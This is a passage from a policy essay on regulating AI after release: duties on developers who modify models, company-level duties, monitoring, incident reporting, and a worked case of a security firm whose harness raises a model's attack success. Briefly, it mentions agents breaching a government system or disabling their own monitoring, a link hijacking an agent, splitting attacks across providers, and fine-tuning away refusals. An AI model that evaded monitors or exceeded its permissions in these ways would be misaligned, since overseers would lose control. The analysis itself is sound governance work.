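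Regulating all downstream developers directly would be difficult, because they are numerous and varied, and most of their projects are harmless. Williams and colleagues therefore expect that original developers will have to reduce the risks of modification, for instance by restricting which changes customers can make. Governments could also issue voluntary guidance or clarify how liability law applies. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes their position as putting guidance and duties on original developers ahead of direct regulation. Williams and colleagues do not rule out direct duties where downstream developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

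Their preferred order works well for a model that runs only on its developer's service, because the developer can inspect the fine-tuning data, test the result and close an account. A developer that releases a model's weights loses this control. It can test beforehand what a determined user could turn the model into, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but after release only the downstream developer can act. Duties placed directly on downstream developers therefore matter most for open models, though they are also hardest to enforce there.

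It is hard to choose what should trigger such a duty. Europe's one-third rule is based on training compute, so it misses work on the harness. A rule based on how much more capable the product has become would cover the right cases, but a company would have to test the product to find out whether the rule required testing. A rule based on permissions would be easier to check. A law could, for example, cover anyone who sells an agent that runs commands on other people's computers without approval for each one. The seller would have to test the whole product, limit its default permissions and provide a way to stop it.

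Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw without training a model, so a compute rule would not have applied to him. A required security check on software with such broad access could have found the flaw that let a malicious link take over the agent. But OpenClaw was free, open-source software that he published by himself, so a rule limited to sellers would have exempted it. Extending the rule to everyone who publishes code would burden a very large number of hobbyists.

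### Duties on the company as a whole

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, policy analyst Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan instead propose regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI. A company would be covered if, for example, its annual spending on AI research and development passed a set threshold. Covered companies would have duties about how they operate, including how they protect their model weights and use unreleased models.

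Ball and Ramakrishnan see several advantages in a trigger based on the company rather than on a single model. Lawmakers would not have to keep revising a technical threshold as training methods change. A company could not escape its duties by splitting its training among several models or moving its effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Small companies would stay exempt even if they trained an efficient model, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider desirable because heavy rules could stop new competitors from growing.

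This approach covers many of the incidents that rules on training runs would miss. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, its Medicare breach and xAI's accidental change to Grok's prompt all happened inside large AI developers. However, a duty to operate carefully only helps uncover faults if somebody checks for them, and OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o did not detect the flattery.

Some companies now let outsiders do part of the checking. In November 2026 OpenAI began a trial with assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce working inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site environment, conversations with employees, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The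 review does not assess whether the company's decisions were safe.

Voluntary commitments also have a weakness that law could correct. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Its current policy separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures by itself. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This argument may also suit its competitors, but it would be much weaker if all large developers had the same legal duty.

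The main gap is that companies below the spending threshold are exempt. If the law applied only above $1 billion a year in research spending, a company that spent $50 million on further training could build something like Composer 2 and remain exempt, even though it had made an existing model much more capable. Lowering the threshold would cover more of these companies but lose some of the simplicity that makes the proposal attractive. It would also do nothing about criminal groups or companies outside the government's reach.

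### Monitoring use and reporting incidents

A provider that runs a model for its customers can look for misuse as it happens. This is how Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign. A company can also monitor its own agents. OpenAI says it monitors every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and evaluation. Its monitors read the model's reasoning and call in a security team, which can interrupt risky actions.

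Such monitoring requires extra computing, which *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring. A company with tight margins might not pay for that unless its competitors had to as well.

Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use, and found that some commercial technology already existed for 15 of them. However, the ratings assume a cooperative provider and users with low to medium skill. None of the 20 was adequate against a state that ran the model itself. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

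Privacy limits how closely even a willing provider should monitor requests. A record of everyone's requests may contain medical questions, business plans and private letters, while a record of a training run contains little about the public. Checking each request separately would be less intrusive, but it would miss an attack divided into innocent-looking pieces. To detect such an attack, a provider has to keep requests and compare them. An attacker can also spread the pieces among several providers, none of which will see the whole plan unless they share data.

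Governments could ask providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Ansari notes that this is easier for the few customers who rent large training clusters than for the many small, automated requests to a finished model. A provider could require proof of identity only for riskier uses, such as running an agent for days or turning off cyber safeguards. Stolen accounts would still get through these checks. The French-speaking activist, for example, used stolen access to Claude.

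Open weights limit these rules more fundamentally, because someone who runs a model on their own computer has no provider to monitor them. Fine-tuning can also remove the model's built-in refusals. Controls outside the model, such as a cloud company's power to close an account, may still work, but only if the user needs a cloud company.

Incident reporting starts with the harm instead of the use, so victims as well as providers can supply information. The definition of an incident determines which events are reported. OpenAI's governance framework defines systemic risk to include a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single event. A reporting duty limited to events of that scale would not have covered the Medicare breach, which caused less harm, even though regulators need to be warned when an agent breaks into a government computer.

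A better rule would also cover near misses, such as an agent entering a system without permission or disabling its own monitoring. It would need to set a deadline that starts when the company finds the problem and specify where to send the report. Both would have helped after the Medicare breach. But a strict deadline could not have made up for the weeks before OpenAI's staff noticed the breach, so effective reporting also depends on monitoring that detects problems quickly.

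### A small firm with a better harness

Suppose twelve people start a company selling automated security tests. They download an open-weight model that a large developer published a year ago. They don't train it further, but they build a harness that raises its success rate on simulated network attacks from 20% to 45%.

The original developer tested the model before release. It considered a score of 40% dangerous, and the model scored 20%. Adding a margin of 15 points for later improvements gave 35%, so the developer published the weights. With the new harness, the model scores 5 points above the danger threshold. A margin of 25 points would have prevented the release, but it would also have held back models whose harnesses never improve that much. If the developer repeats its test with the new harness, it will discover the mistake, but it can't recall the weights.

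Europe's one-third rule doesn't cover the firm, because it has done no training. A duty on anyone selling agents that can attack networks would cover it, and it is the only company that has both the model and the new harness. The firm could probably afford to run a test, since each attempt at AISI's hardest simulated network cost a few hundred dollars with recent OpenAI models. It could not easily build a test, which took AISI five months, so a government that imposed this duty should also provide the tests.

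Rules on large companies would exempt the firm. They might cover the model's original developer, but only if it is in a country with such rules.

Monitoring depends on how the firm sells its product. If it runs the agent on its own servers, it can check that customers own the networks they are testing and report those who don't. If customers download the harness and run everything themselves, nobody monitors how they use it, and the authorities will probably learn of misuse from victims.

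The firm's product may be less alarming than its score suggests. In 2025, AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, so on those figures a year-old open model would now be 18 to 22 months behind. Changing the model has also improved results much more than changing the harness in the hardest exploitation tests. The more likely danger is many cheap attacks on poorly protected organizations. Standard security practices can stop most of these attacks.

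A criminal group could build the same harness and ignore every duty described here. The outcome would then depend mainly on the developer's decision to publish the weights a year earlier and on how well the victims had protected their networks.
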